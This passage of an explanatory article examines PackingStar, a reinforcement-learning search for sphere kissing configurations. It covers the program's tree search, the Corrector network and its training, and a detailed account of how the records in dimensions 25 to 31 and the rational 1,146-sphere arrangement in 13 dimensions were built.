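| Leech's, from 1967 | −1, −3/4, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/2 |
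| Szöllősi's, from 2023 | −1, −4/5, −1/2, −3/10, 0, 1/5, 1/2 |

All three have the same number of vectors and 240 touching pairs each, but a game restricted to the four cosines of D5 could not produce the other two.

Szöllősi found his configuration because he applied the restriction to only some pairs. He fixed four vectors and required every new vector to have a cosine of −1, −1/2, 0 or 1/2 with each of those four, but he allowed any cosine up to 1/2 between new vectors. This left 78 candidates, of which at most 36 could be used together, giving 40 vectors in all. Of the four ways to choose 36, two gave the cosines of D5 and two gave the new configuration, whose cosines include −4/5, −3/10 and 1/5.

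PackingStar can relax its rules in a similar way by letting C₂ contain every number up to 1/2. Even then, each new vector's cosines with the core must come from the short list, so the search cannot find an irregular arrangement that has no suitable core. The Filler also cannot shift a group of spheres slightly to open a gap, because a small rotation would usually change their cosines to values not on the list. Takhanov and Yun later used such adjustments to fit extra spheres in dimensions 25 to 31.

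## How do the two players learn?

Only the Corrector contains a neural network. The Filler learns by recording how large the finished tables were after each of its choices and repeating the choices that led to large ones.

### The Filler's search tree

The Filler's choices form a tree. The root is the starting table, and each branch adds one column of cosines, so a path from the root is a sequence of added vectors. For each table in the tree, the program stores only its branches, the number of visits and the total of the final sizes. It rebuilds the table by replaying the path.

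An episode starts at the root and moves down by comparing scores. Suppose the program has visited a table N times and has followed one of its branches k times, with final sizes that average A. The score of that branch is

kA/(k + 1) + τ√(ln(N + 1)/(k + 1)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is a constant. The first term favours branches that led to large arrangements, and the second favours branches with few visits. Trying a new branch has the score

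τ√ln(N + 1).

The textbook version of this method tries every branch once before it revisits any. Here, a table can have billions of possible columns, so the search would never get past the first level. Ma and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to k, which makes the score of an untried branch finite.

Comparing the two scores shows that the program tries a new branch only when

τ√ln(N + 1) ≥ A(1 + 1/√(k + 1))

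for every existing branch. The left side grows very slowly with N. If a table has one branch and its average A is twice τ, the second branch comes after about 120 visits. If A is three times τ, it takes roughly 10,000. The choice of τ therefore largely determines how broad the search is. Since A is a number of spheres, often in the hundreds, τ has to be of a similar size, or the search would never leave its first branch.

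To open a new branch, the Filler picks a legal column at random, whereas the Go program AlphaGo used a neural network to suggest promising moves to its tree search. The Filler then completes the table by adding random legal vectors until none fits. It makes r such completions and keeps the largest. If one random completion has a 10 percent chance of reaching a good size, the best of 20 has an 88 percent chance.

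The Corrector and the Filler then take turns deleting and refilling, and the program adds the final size to the statistics of every table on the path. A branch's score therefore also depends on how well the Corrector can repair what follows it.

### Labels for similar branches

The tree contains a lot of repetition because it generally treats each order of adding the same vectors as a separate path. Thirteen vectors can join a table in about 6.2 billion orders, and what the program learns on one path doesn't help it on the others.

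Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each table a label when it first contains n independent vectors, where n is the dimension. Tables with the same label share their statistics. The label consists of p-adic invariants, which come from number theory and are computed from a table of fractions one prime number at a time. This method works only if all the cosines are fractions.

Part of the label needs no number theory. The determinant of a table of cosines is the square of the volume of the box that the vectors span. For two vectors, it is 1 minus the square of their cosine. Suppose an arrangement contains two different cores, with tables G and H. Each vector of the second core is a weighted sum of the vectors of the first, and the weights are fractions because all the cosines are. If P is the table of these weights, then H = PGPᵀ, so

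det H = (det P)² det G.

The two determinants can differ only by a factor that is the square of a fraction. In the 24-vector configuration in four dimensions, for example, a core of four perpendicular vectors has determinant 1 and another core has determinant 1/4, or (1/2)². After the program removes all square factors, every core of an arrangement gives the same number.

This explains why a core of two coins at right angles is a bad start in the plane. Its determinant is 1, while the determinant for two coins 60 degrees apart is 3/4. The ratio of these determinants isn't the square of a fraction, so no arrangement in the plane with rational cosines can contain both pairs. The Filler therefore can't build the hexagon from that core.

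The determinant doesn't detect every such obstacle. Three vectors with cosines 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 have determinant 9/16, and three perpendicular vectors have determinant 1. Both determinants are squares, yet no arrangement in three dimensions with rational cosines contains both triples. The rest of the label detects this. The program reduces the table to diagonal form, factors the diagonal entries and computes a number from 0 to 7 for each odd prime. For the triple with determinant 9/16, the diagonal entries are 1, 3/4 and 3/4, and the number for the prime 3 is 4.

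| Core | Determinant | Without square factors | Number for the prime 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vectors at 60 degrees | 3/4 | 3 | 2 |
| Two vectors at 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three perpendicular vectors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three vectors with cosines 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 9/16 | 1 | 4 |

For each label, the program keeps the number of episodes, their average final size and the variance of the sizes. It gives up on a label when all three of these conditions hold:

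- the number of episodes has reached a set minimum;
- the average size is below a set threshold;
- the variance is at or below another threshold.

When the search next reaches a table with that label, it records the label's average as the result and skips the random completions and the Corrector's rounds. The third condition prevents this shortcut for labels whose results vary widely, but it may not prevent it for a label with a rare excellent result. If 999 episodes end with 1,000 vectors and one ends with 1,100, the 1,100-vector episode is the one that matters for a record, but it raises the average only to 1,000.1 and the standard deviation only to about 3.

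Ma and colleagues found that episodes with the same label tend to end in arrangements of similar size. Two arrangements that share a core always have the same label, however much they differ elsewhere, so the paper's claim that labels in theory separate different families of arrangements is too strong. For example, the classical 40-vector configuration in five dimensions and Leech's share 32 vectors that span the space, so they have the same label.

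For the same reason, the labels didn't affect which branches were chosen in some of PackingStar's most important searches. In the search behind the records in dimensions 25 to 31, every vector came from the Leech lattice. The lattice's vectors have whole-number coordinates (up to a common scale), so each is a weighted sum of any 24 independent ones, with fractions as weights. Every core therefore has the same label, and pruning by label would have removed either everything or nothing. Most seeded games start from a seed that already spans the space, and the labels can't distinguish branches in those games either. They can help in searches that start from scratch or from a lower-dimensional seed.

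### The Corrector's network

The Corrector chooses which spheres to delete from a full table. Its network receives a row of numbers for each sphere, the cosines with the n core vectors, and first processes each row separately with the same three layers. The rows then pass through 12 layers of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other. Here it lets the network take all the other spheres into account when evaluating each one.

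The network has two outputs. One is the probability of keeping each sphere, which the program uses to randomly choose which spheres outside the core stay. The other is a single number that predicts how much the table will grow in the remaining rounds.

The order of the spheres carries no geometric information, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Ma and colleagues built the network so that shuffling the rows shuffles the probabilities in the same way and leaves the predicted growth unchanged. This holds for the spheres outside the core, but if the program reorders the core or picks a different one, the input numbers change, and the network may give different outputs for the same arrangement.

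After computing the probabilities, the network draws independently for each sphere whether to keep or delete it. It can mark a whole group for deletion by giving every member a low probability of being kept. But it can't choose at random between deleting one group and deleting another in a single move. If each group should be deleted half the time, the independent draws will usually delete some spheres from both.

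For the 24-dimensional game, the network has 35.5 million adjustable parameters, 34.7 million of them in the attention layers. It is far smaller than a modern language model.

### Training by reward

The Corrector's reward is the change in the number of spheres after one round of deleting and refilling, multiplied by a constant. For example, if the Corrector deletes 30 spheres from a table of 480 and the Filler then brings the table up to 484, the change is +4; if the Filler reaches only 478, it is −2. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final size minus the starting size, so the Corrector's goal matches the Filler's.

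The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of policy gradient. A policy-gradient method adjusts a network's parameters so that choices that turn out better than expected become more probable. In the example, suppose the episode has only one round and the network had predicted a growth of 1. The actual growth was 4, which is 3 more than predicted, so training makes the deletions more probable. If the growth had been −2, training would make them less probable. In longer episodes, the calculation also credits a deletion with part of the growth in later rounds.

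PPO limits how far one batch of episodes can change the network. With a common limit of 20 percent, PPO stops rewarding further increases in the probability of a set of deletions once it is 20 percent higher than when the Corrector chose that set. An extra term in the training objective keeps the probabilities from settling too early near 0 or 1.

This feedback is sparse. The Corrector made a separate decision about almost every one of the 480 spheres, but it receives a single number, +4, for all of them. It therefore needs many episodes to learn which deletions mattered.

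A second training signal, contrastive learning, uses information already in the table, so nobody has to label data by hand. The program groups the spheres with the same procedure it uses to cut finished tables into seeds. Training then makes the network's internal descriptions of spheres more alike within a group and less alike between groups. This affects only the first three layers, which process one sphere at a time. They have to learn to recognise a sphere's role in the whole arrangement from its cosines with the core.

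In the published algorithm, each game includes many episodes, and the next game begins with a new tree and an untrained Corrector. A trained Corrector couldn't move directly to another dimension anyway, because the number of cosines its network receives for each sphere would change. Between games, PackingStar keeps its collection of finished arrangements and the seeds cut from them.

### Computing power

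The program runs on many processors. One server holds the tree, the statistics for each label and the largest table found so far. The other machines, called workers, get a starting point from it, carry out the random completions and the Corrector's rounds, and send back the final size. A separate process collects the episodes, trains the network and sends the new version to all the workers. Only the server can change the tree, and it makes one change at a time, so simultaneous updates from two workers cannot corrupt the statistics.

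Completing tables takes much of the computing time because the program has to recalculate the legal columns after every added vector. In the first version of the preprint, Ma and colleagues say they ran the calculations on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), using the company's standard library for matrix arithmetic.

The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that PackingStar ran jobs on the scale of a thousand GPUs. The engineers wrote their own low-level routines, which made the search several times faster, and the system saved its progress automatically so that interrupted jobs could resume. Ma and colleagues don't report how many GPUs each search used or how long it ran, so it is unknown how much computation each record took. This also makes it difficult to tell how much of the success came from the method and how much from computation.

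### Does the learning help?

The Corrector very likely helps. The main evidence is an experiment in which Ma and colleagues removed it and got weaker results on all nine problems. If the Corrector made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the full system would have only a 1 in 512 chance of doing better on all nine.

The experiment doesn't establish that the Corrector's training helps, because removing the Corrector also stops the program from deleting spheres and refilling the gaps. Optimisation programs often improve a solution by destroying part of it and repairing it, and many choose the part at random. A Corrector that deleted the same number of spheres at random might have achieved some or all of the same improvement. Testing this would require a version with random deletions and the same computing time.

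The experiment also doesn't remove the labels or the contrastive signal separately, so it doesn't test what either contributes. The argument about the Leech lattice shows that the labels were irrelevant to one important search, but their value in other cases, such as 13 dimensions, is still unknown.

A comparison with a strong search program that doesn't learn would be even more informative. When all the vectors come from a fixed list, finding the largest compatible subset is the maximum clique problem, a standard task in computer science. Each vector is a point in a network, two points are linked if their vectors can appear together, and the goal is to find the largest group in which every two points are linked. An exact solution, like Szöllősi's for 78 candidates, is probably infeasible for the 196,560 candidates from the Leech lattice, but researchers have spent decades developing fast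 programs that add, remove and swap points without any training. Until someone runs one of these programs on the same problems with the same computing time, nobody can say whether PackingStar needed reinforcement learning to find its records.

### Can anyone repeat the search?

The latest version of the preprint adds the implementation details that were missing when the news coverage appeared. Its 20 pseudocode algorithms cover the tree search, the labels, the network, its training and the seeding of new games in enough detail for a programmer to write a similar system.

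Repeating the original runs is harder because Ma and colleagues give the size of the network but list five settings for the tree search and 14 for the training without their values. The missing values include τ, the number r of random completions, all three thresholds for giving up on a label, and the number of rounds in an episode. By the formula for new branches, a modest change in τ can raise the number of visits before a second branch from about 120 to about 10,000.

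The public repository contains the main configurations and some code. According to the availability statement, the code is for verification, so it doesn't include the programs that ran the search and trained the Corrector. Anyone can check that the configurations are valid, but repeating the search would require rewriting those programs and guessing their settings.

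## How were the records in dimensions 25 to 31 built?

PackingStar set all seven records by finding better components for Leech lifting, the construction mathematicians had used to set the previous records. Leech lifting starts with the 196,560 vectors of the Leech configuration and replaces some of them with two or three copies each, tilted into the extra dimensions. *Rigidity of spherical codes* (Cohn, Jiao and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method.

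A small version works with the six coins. If we replace every second coin with two balls, one tilted above the plane and one below, three balls remain in the plane and six are tilted, so nine balls touch the central one in three dimensions. This is fewer than the maximum of 12, but the same step in 25 dimensions beat every arrangement known before 2011.

### The lemma

Takhanov and Yun state the method as a lemma for 24 + k dimensions, where k is between 1 and 7. It has three ingredients:

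- Subsets S₁, S₂, … of the Leech vectors. No two subsets share a vector, and any two vectors in the same subset have a cosine of at most 1/4.
- A kissing configuration K in the k extra dimensions, divided into parts T₁, T₂, …, with one part for each subset. Any two vectors in the same part have a cosine of at most −1/2, so they are at least 120 degrees apart.
- A second kissing configuration K′ in the extra dimensions. Its vectors must be at least 30 degrees from every vector of K, which means a cosine of at most √3/2.

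A part can have at most three vectors. If a part has m vectors, the squared length of their sum is at most m − m(m − 1)/2. This is negative when m is 4 or more, which is impossible for a squared length. Three vectors fit only if they sum to zero, so they form an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair. In practice the parts are triangles and pairs of opposite vectors.

The new configuration contains three kinds of vectors. Each Leech vector u outside the subsets becomes (u, 0), and these vectors form the bulk. For each u in Sᵢ, the construction adds a lifted vector (√(2/3) u, √(1/3) t) for every t in Tᵢ. Each w in K′ becomes (0, w), which forms part of the auxiliary block. All of these vectors have length 1, the lifted ones because 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

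Different vectors in the Leech configuration have a cosine of at most 1/2, and so do different vectors in K. That is enough to check every kind of pair by hand:

| Pair | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| Two bulk vectors | 1/2 |
| Bulk and lifted | √(2/3) × 1/2 ≈ 0.41 |
| Lifted, same u, different t | 2/3 − (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2 |
| Lifted, different u from one subset, same t | (2/3)(1/4) + 1/3 = 1/2 |
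| Lifted, different u from one subset, different t | (2/3)(1/4) − (1/3)(1/2) = 0 |
| Lifted, from different subsets | (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2 |
| Auxiliary and bulk | 0 |
| Auxiliary and lifted | √(1/3) × √3/2 = 1/2 |
| Two auxiliary vectors | 1/2 |

No pair exceeds 1/2, so the result is a kissing configuration.

The fractions 2/3 and 1/3 are the only ones that work with triangles. Let s be the share of a lifted vector's squared length in the extra dimensions. Two copies of the same u have cosine (1 − s) − s/2, which is at most 1/2 only if s is at least 1/3. Two neighbours from the same subset with the same t can have cosine (1 − s)/4 + s, which is at most 1/2 only if s is at most 1/3. With opposite pairs, any s from 1/4 to 1/3 works. Cohn and colleagues had already given this range for 25 dimensions, and Takhanov and Yun later used it to fit in two more spheres there.

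### Counting the vectors

Lifting removes each u in Sᵢ once and adds |Tᵢ| copies, where |Tᵢ| is the number of vectors in the part. The total is therefore

196,560 + Σ(|Tᵢ| − 1)|Sᵢ| + |K′|.

If all the subsets have the same size, that size is simply multiplied by Σ(|Tᵢ| − 1). This multiplier equals the number of vectors in K minus the number of parts, so a division into fewer parts gives a larger configuration. PackingStar's subsets all have 496 vectors:

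| Dimension | Vectors in K | Parts | Multiplier | Auxiliary block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 pair | 1 | 0 | 197,056 |
| 26 | 6 | 2 triangles | 4 | 6 | 198,550 |
| 27 | 12 | 2 triangles, 3 pairs | 7 | 12 | 200,044 |
| 28 | 24 | 8 triangles | 16 | 24 | 204,520 |
| 29 | 40 | 12 triangles, 2 pairs | 26 | 40 | 209,496 |
| 30 | 72 | 24 triangles | 48 | 72 | 220,440 |
| 31 | 126 | 42 triangles | 84 | 126 | 238,350 |

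In 25 dimensions there is one extra direction, and K consists of the two points 1 and −1 on a line. The construction removes 496 Leech vectors, leaving 196,064, and adds two lifted copies of each removed vector, for a total of 196,064 + 992 = 197,056. There is no auxiliary block, because K already contains both unit vectors on the line.

In 31 dimensions, the 42 triangles need 42 subsets, which contain 20,832 vectors in total. Removing these vectors leaves a bulk of 175,728. Three lifted copies of each removed vector add 62,496, and the auxiliary block adds 126, for a total of 238,350.

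This also explains why the gains beyond 196,560 in dimensions 26, 28, 30 and 31 are all multiples of 1,990. Each triangle adds 2 × 496 vectors through lifting, and the auxiliary block has three vectors for every triangle in those dimensions, so the total is 995 vectors for one triangle and 1,990 for two.

The method stops being competitive in 32 dimensions. The kissing number in the eight extra dimensions is 240, which limits the multiplier to 160 and the auxiliary block to 240 vectors. Even with enough separate subsets of 496, the total would be at most 276,160, less than the 347,584 that Yang and colleagues reached with a construction based on error-correcting codes.

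### The records of 2011 and 2016

Until 2011, the records in these dimensions dated from 1982 and came from lattices that extend the Leech lattice one dimension at a time. In 25 dimensions, the record was only 96 more than the Leech lattice's 196,560. Cohn and colleagues found such small increases hard to believe. They first kept every Leech vector and searched by computer for others that would fit, which added 140 vectors in 25 dimensions. Removing Leech vectors and lifting them worked much better.

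Their simplest subset has 288 vectors and lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. In suitable coordinates, 32 of the vectors have one entry equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. The other 256 have sixteen entries equal to 1/4 or −1/4, with signs from the Nordstrom–Robinson code, a list of 256 sign patterns in which any two differ in at least six places. Two of these 256 vectors whose signs differ in d places have cosine (16 − 2d)/16, which is at most 1/4 when d is at least 6. A vector of the first kind has cosine 1/4 or −1/4 with every vector of the second kind.

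Cohn and colleagues then found a subset of 480 vectors by computer search. They also proved that no such subset can have more than 850.

They got further subsets by applying random symmetries of the Leech lattice to the first one. A symmetry preserves all the cosines, so the image is another valid subset, but any vectors it shares with earlier subsets have to be deleted. A counting argument guarantees a symmetry for which this overlap is no larger than average. The resulting bound in 31 dimensions was 230,872, which was 28,180 above the 1982 record. PackingStar's gain in that dimension was about a fifth as large.

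Kallal, Kan and Wang (2016), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31*, raised the subset size to 488 using simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. At each step, their program tried either to add a random compatible vector or to remove a random one, and removals became less likely as the run went on. Adding compatible vectors in random order until none fits gives only about 238 on average.

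Dimensions 25 to 30 need at most 24 subsets, and Kallal and colleagues found 24 that don't overlap, each with the full 488 vectors. The 31-dimensional construction needed 51. A random image of the first subset would share about 29 vectors on average with the 24 already in use. Kallal and colleagues chose the best images they could find, and the remaining 27 subsets had about 477 vectors each. As a result, the old record of 232,874 in dimension 31 is 286 less than 196,560 + 75 × 488, the total that full-sized subsets would have given.

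### A subset of 496 vectors

PackingStar first collected many subsets of 488 vectors and compared them. According to Ma and colleagues, one was highly symmetric and contained a block from the largest possible 16-dimensional arrangement with cosines of at most 1/4. That arrangement has 288 vectors, and Cohn and colleagues had used it in 2011. PackingStar cut the subset into blocks, started new games from them and reached 496 vectors.

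The 496-vector subsets it found differ in detail, but all divide into 29 blocks. Each block consists of mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites. Twenty-eight blocks each have 16 vectors and span eight dimensions, and the last has 48 vectors and spans all 24, for a total of 28 × 16 + 48 = 496.

In the usual coordinates, where each Leech vector has squared length 32, the block of 48 comes from dividing the 24 coordinates into 12 pairs. Each pair gives the four vectors with entries ±4 in those two places and zeros elsewhere. Two vectors from the same pair are opposite or have inner product 4 × 4 − 4 × 4 = 0. Vectors from different pairs have no nonzero place in common, so their inner product is also 0.

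This block restricts the others. A cosine of 1/4 corresponds to an inner product of 8. If another vector had entries ±2 in both places of a pair, its inner product with one of the four vectors there would be 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 16, which is too large. A Leech vector with eight entries of ±2 can therefore join only if those entries fall in eight different pairs.

In one of the subsets, Ma and colleagues divide the other 448 vectors into groups of 128, 128 and 192, each confined to 16 of the 24 coordinates. The group of 192 is part of a 288-vector arrangement like the one from 2011. Kallal and colleagues, by contrast, saw no obvious structure in their subsets.

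Yang and colleagues checked five of PackingStar's subsets in whole-number arithmetic. Each has 122,760 pairs of vectors, and the largest inner product is exactly 8.

The annealing search allows a partial comparison of PackingStar with a program that doesn't learn. Kallal and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they considered only subsets that contain the opposite of every vector. This restriction didn't rule out 496, since all the blocks in PackingStar's subsets contain their opposites too. But their 2016 search is weak evidence of what annealing could do with PackingStar's hardware. The upper bound of 850 also doesn't rule out much larger subsets.

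### Triangles instead of pairs

Replacing pairs with triangles increases the multiplier, because six vectors of K contribute 4 to it as two triangles but only 3 as three pairs. Cohn and colleagues wrote that they didn't know the best way to divide K. They split it into regular hexagons where they could and cut each hexagon into two triangles. This uses all the vectors when k is 2, 4 or 6. When k was 3, 5 or 7, they used the hexagon method on a cross-section with one dimension fewer and divided the remaining vectors into opposite pairs.

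The effect is easiest to see for k = 3. Before scaling to length 1, the twelve vectors each have two coordinates equal to ±1 and one equal to 0. The six whose coordinates sum to zero form a hexagon, which splits into two triangles. The other six are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and their opposites. No three of these sum to zero, so they can only form pairs, and the multiplier is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

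PackingStar kept this division in 27 dimensions, although a better one exists. Yang and colleagues divided the twelve vectors into four triangles, one in each row:

| First vector | Second vector | Third vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| (−1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |

Each row sums to zero, so its vectors form an equilateral triangle. The twelve vectors contain four hexagons, and each row takes its triangle from a different hexagon, so no two rows use both halves of the same one. The multiplier rises from 7 to 8. With PackingStar's own subsets, this gives 200,540 spheres, 496 more than PackingStar's record, which had improved on the previous one by 68. The oversight is surprising because the twelve vectors contain only eight triangles, few enough to try every combination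 by hand.

PackingStar improved the division in 29 and 31 dimensions. In five dimensions, the 2011 method divides 40 vectors into 8 triangles and 8 pairs, which gives a multiplier of 24. PackingStar divides them into 12 triangles and 2 pairs, which raises the multiplier to 26. No division of these vectors can do better, because splitting 40 vectors into parts of three or fewer takes at least 14 parts.

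In seven dimensions, the 2011 method divides the 126 vectors into 24 triangles and 27 pairs, which gives a multiplier of 75. PackingStar divided them into 42 triangles, which raises the multiplier to 84, the maximum for 126 vectors.

Ma and colleagues prove that no division into 21 hexagons could have produced these triangles. Their argument is simple when the vectors are written with eight coordinates that sum to zero. Of the 126 vectors, 56 have one entry equal to 1, one equal to −1 and six zeros. The other 70 have four entries equal to 1/2 and four equal to −1/2. A hexagon consists of three vectors that sum to zero, together with their opposites. An odd number of vectors of the second type would leave a fraction in every coordinate of the sum, so either none or two of the three are of that type. Every hexagon therefore contains one or three opposite pairs of the first type. Twenty-one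 hexagons would contain an odd number of these pairs in total, but there are 28.

The best division based on hexagons has 20 hexagons and three leftover pairs, which gives a multiplier of 83. Most of the improvement from 75 therefore did not require the less regular arrangement that PackingStar found. Ma and colleagues have no geometric explanation for the 42 triangles.

Finding them is also a much smaller problem than finding a subset of 496. Each of the 126 vectors is at 120 degrees to 32 others, which gives 672 triangles, and the task is to choose 42 that include each vector exactly once. This is an exact-cover problem, which existing software could probably have solved without reinforcement learning.

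### The auxiliary block

Cohn et al. and Kallal et al. left the space around the origin of the extra dimensions empty. Ma et al. added a second copy of K there, rotated so that each of its vectors is at least 30 degrees from every vector in the first copy.

In two extra dimensions, K is a hexagon, and turning the second copy by 30 degrees puts each new vector halfway between two old ones. In three extra dimensions, K has twelve vectors, and Yang and colleagues turn the second copy by 45 degrees about one axis. The smallest angle between an old vector and a new one is then about 31.4 degrees.

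In four dimensions, where there is more room, the first copy consists of the 24 vectors with two nonzero entries, each ±1/√2 after scaling. The second consists of the eight vectors with a single nonzero entry of ±1 and the sixteen with all entries equal to ±1/2. The largest cosine between a vector in one copy and a vector in the other is 1/√2, so the copies are at least 45 degrees apart.

The angle condition involves only the extra coordinates, so the auxiliary block doesn't depend on the Leech subsets. It would also have fitted into the older configurations, adding 126 spheres to the 2011 and 2016 records in 31 dimensions without any new search.

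### Where the gains came from

The table splits each gain by source. The larger subsets add eight vectors for each unit of the old multiplier, and the better division adds 496 for each unit by which it raises the multiplier.

| Dimension | Larger subsets | Fewer parts | Auxiliary block | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
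| 28 | 16 × 8 = 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 24 × 8 = 192 | 2 × 496 = 992 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 48 × 8 = 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
| 31 | 75 × 8 + 286 = 886 | 9 × 496 = 4,464 | 126 | 5,476 |
| All seven | 1,686 | 5,456 | 280 | 7,422 |

The 286 in the row for 31 dimensions is the old shortfall from undersized subsets. PackingStar's 42 subsets are all full-sized, which was easier to achieve because the new division needs nine fewer subsets than the old one.

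In dimensions 25 to 28 and in 30, most of the gain comes from the larger subsets and the rest from the auxiliary block. The two largest gains, in dimensions 29 and 31, come mainly from dividing K into fewer parts. Using fewer parts accounts for almost three quarters of the spheres added across all seven dimensions.

The Leech subsets that Kallal and colleagues published in 2016 would have been enough for most of the gain in 31 dimensions. Their 42 largest subsets, combined with the 42 triangles and the auxiliary block, would have given a total of at least 237,298. This is 4,424 above the old record, or about four fifths of PackingStar's improvement.

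## Why report 1,146 spheres in 13 dimensions when 1,154 was already known?

PackingStar's 1,146 spheres in 13 dimensions are a record only among rational configurations, those whose cosines are all fractions. The previous best of that kind was the 1,130 that John Leech and Neil Sloane reached in 1971. Some news reports counted 1,146 as a kissing number record, but Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson reached 1,154 in 1999, and Takhanov and Yun still gave that as the best bound in September 2026.

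According to Ma and colleagues, the 1,154-sphere arrangement comes from slightly shifting some of the spheres in the 1,130-sphere arrangement. *A survey on the kissing numbers* (Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin, 2015) describes Zinoviev and Ericson's method as a refinement of concatenation, which places codes in chosen sets of coordinates. The shifted arrangement has 24 more spheres, but it introduces irrational cosines. When a sphere moves until it touches others, its new position solves a quadratic equation, and the square root usually appears in its cosines with the remaining spheres.

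PackingStar could not have found the 1,154 spheres, because its search in 13 dimensions allowed only a few cosines, all multiples of 1/4. The 1,130-sphere arrangement is therefore the right comparison for its search. The new arrangement of 1,146 spheres could still lead to a record if small shifts made room for nine more.

### What exact cosines offer

Rational cosines make an arrangement easier to check exactly, but they help more with algebra. If we scale the 1,146 vectors to squared length 4, all their inner products are whole numbers. Any sum or difference of these vectors then has a whole-number squared length, so any two different points we can reach by adding and subtracting them are at least 1 apart. These points therefore form a lattice, which mathematicians can study with lattice theory. Vectors with irrational cosines usually don't generate a lattice, because their sums and differences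 can come arbitrarily close together.

### How the 1,146 vectors fit together

Ma and colleagues split the 13 coordinates into two groups, the first six and the last seven. Of the 1,146 vectors, 1,008 have half their squared length in each group, 54 are nonzero only in the first six coordinates, and 84 are nonzero only in the last seven.

The 1,008 vectors combine the best known configurations in six and seven dimensions, which have 72 and 126 vectors. Both divide into nine "crosses", sets of mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites. A cross has 8 vectors in the six-dimensional configuration and 14 in the seven-dimensional one. The construction pairs each six-dimensional cross with a seven-dimensional one and forms the vector (x, y)/√2 for every x in the first and y in the second, which gives 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 vectors.

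The cosine between two combined vectors is the average of the cosines between their parts. If both parts differ, each cosine is at most 1/2, and so is the average. If the vectors share one part, their other parts belong to the same cross and have a cosine of at most 0, so the average is at most (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

The 54 extra vectors must be at least 45 degrees from every vector in the 72, and the 84 extra vectors must be at least 45 degrees from every vector in the 126. The cosine of the angle between an extra vector and a combined vector is then at most (1/√2)(1/√2) = 1/2. The two extra sets are perpendicular to each other, so the full arrangement is a kissing configuration of 1,008 + 54 + 84 = 1,146 vectors. In suitable coordinates, the 84 are the vectors with two entries equal to ±1/√2 and five zeros.

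Each of the 1,008 spheres touches 98 others in that part. Twelve of them share its x, six share its y, and 80 differ from it in both. Each of the 1,008 also touches 12 or 18 of the extra spheres.

### A version without opposites

The arrangement above contains the opposite of each of its vectors, because each cross does. The cosines between distinct vectors are −1, 0, ±1/4 and ±1/2. A cosine of −3/4 would require one pair of parts to be opposite and the other pair to be 120 degrees apart. This can't happen, because opposite parts belong to the same cross, so the other two parts also share a cross. No two vectors in a cross are 120 degrees apart.

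PackingStar also found a version in which none of the 1,008 vectors has its opposite in the set. Here the 72 six-dimensional vectors divide into eight blocks of nine instead of nine crosses of eight. Each block consists of three equilateral triangles in mutually perpendicular planes. Pairing these blocks with eight of the seven-dimensional crosses gives 8 × 9 × 14 vectors, again 1,008.

The opposite of x is now in a different block from x, but the opposite of y is still in the same cross as y, so the construction never combines −x with −y. In this part, the cosine −3/4 replaces −1, and each sphere still touches 98 others. The 138 extra vectors can be the same as before, including opposites.

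Ma and colleagues overstate the case when they write that such configurations "fundamentally challenge long-held antipodal paradigms", because arrangements in which some spheres have no opposite were already known. In hexagonal close packing, one of the two standard ways of stacking balls in ordinary space, six of the twelve balls around a central one have no opposite. In Leech's five-dimensional configuration from 1967, 16 of the 40 vectors have none. A part with 1,008 vectors and no opposite pairs is much more unusual. It shows that searches requiring opposites, such as the 2016 search for Leech subsets, can miss very regular arrangements. In this case they would not have missed a larger one, since both versions have 1,146 spheres.

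### Is it useful for sending data?

Ma and colleagues also write that rational structures allow more efficient encoding and decoding. This is doubtful because a receiver works with coordinates, and rational cosines don't guarantee rational coordinates. For example, the hexagon of six coins has rational cosines, but no rotation or scaling gives all six vectors whole-number coordinates in the plane. Noise also disturbs a signal far more than rounding does.

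The division into blocks would help more. To find which of the 1,008 vectors is closest to a received signal, a receiver can choose the best x and the best y separately within each of the nine pairs of crosses, then compare the nine results. One calculation covers both a vector and its opposite, so this takes 9 × (4 + 7) = 99 short inner products instead of 1,008 long ones. An irrational arrangement with the same kind of blocks would have the same advantage.

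### More than 6,000 ties in 14 dimensions

Ma and colleagues turned the 13-dimensional construction into a general recipe, which also reproduces the sizes of several well-known arrangements:

| Dimension | Combined vectors | Extra vectors | Total | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 = 2 + 4 | 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 | 24 | 72 | 72 |
| 8 = 4 + 4 | 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 | 24 + 24 | 240 | 240 |
| 12 = 6 + 6 | 5 × 12 × 12 = 720 | 60 + 60 | 840 | 841 |
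| 13 = 6 + 7 | 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 | 54 + 84 | 1,146 | 1,154 |
| 14 = 7 + 7 | 9 × 14 × 14 = 1,764 | 84 + 84 | 1,932 | 1,932 |
| 16 = 8 + 8 | 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 | 240 + 240 | 4,320 | 4,320 |

Mikhail Ganzhinov set the 14-dimensional record of 1,932 spheres in 2022, using highly symmetric sets of lines. PackingStar found more than 6,000 new arrangements in that dimension, but none has more than 1,932 spheres.

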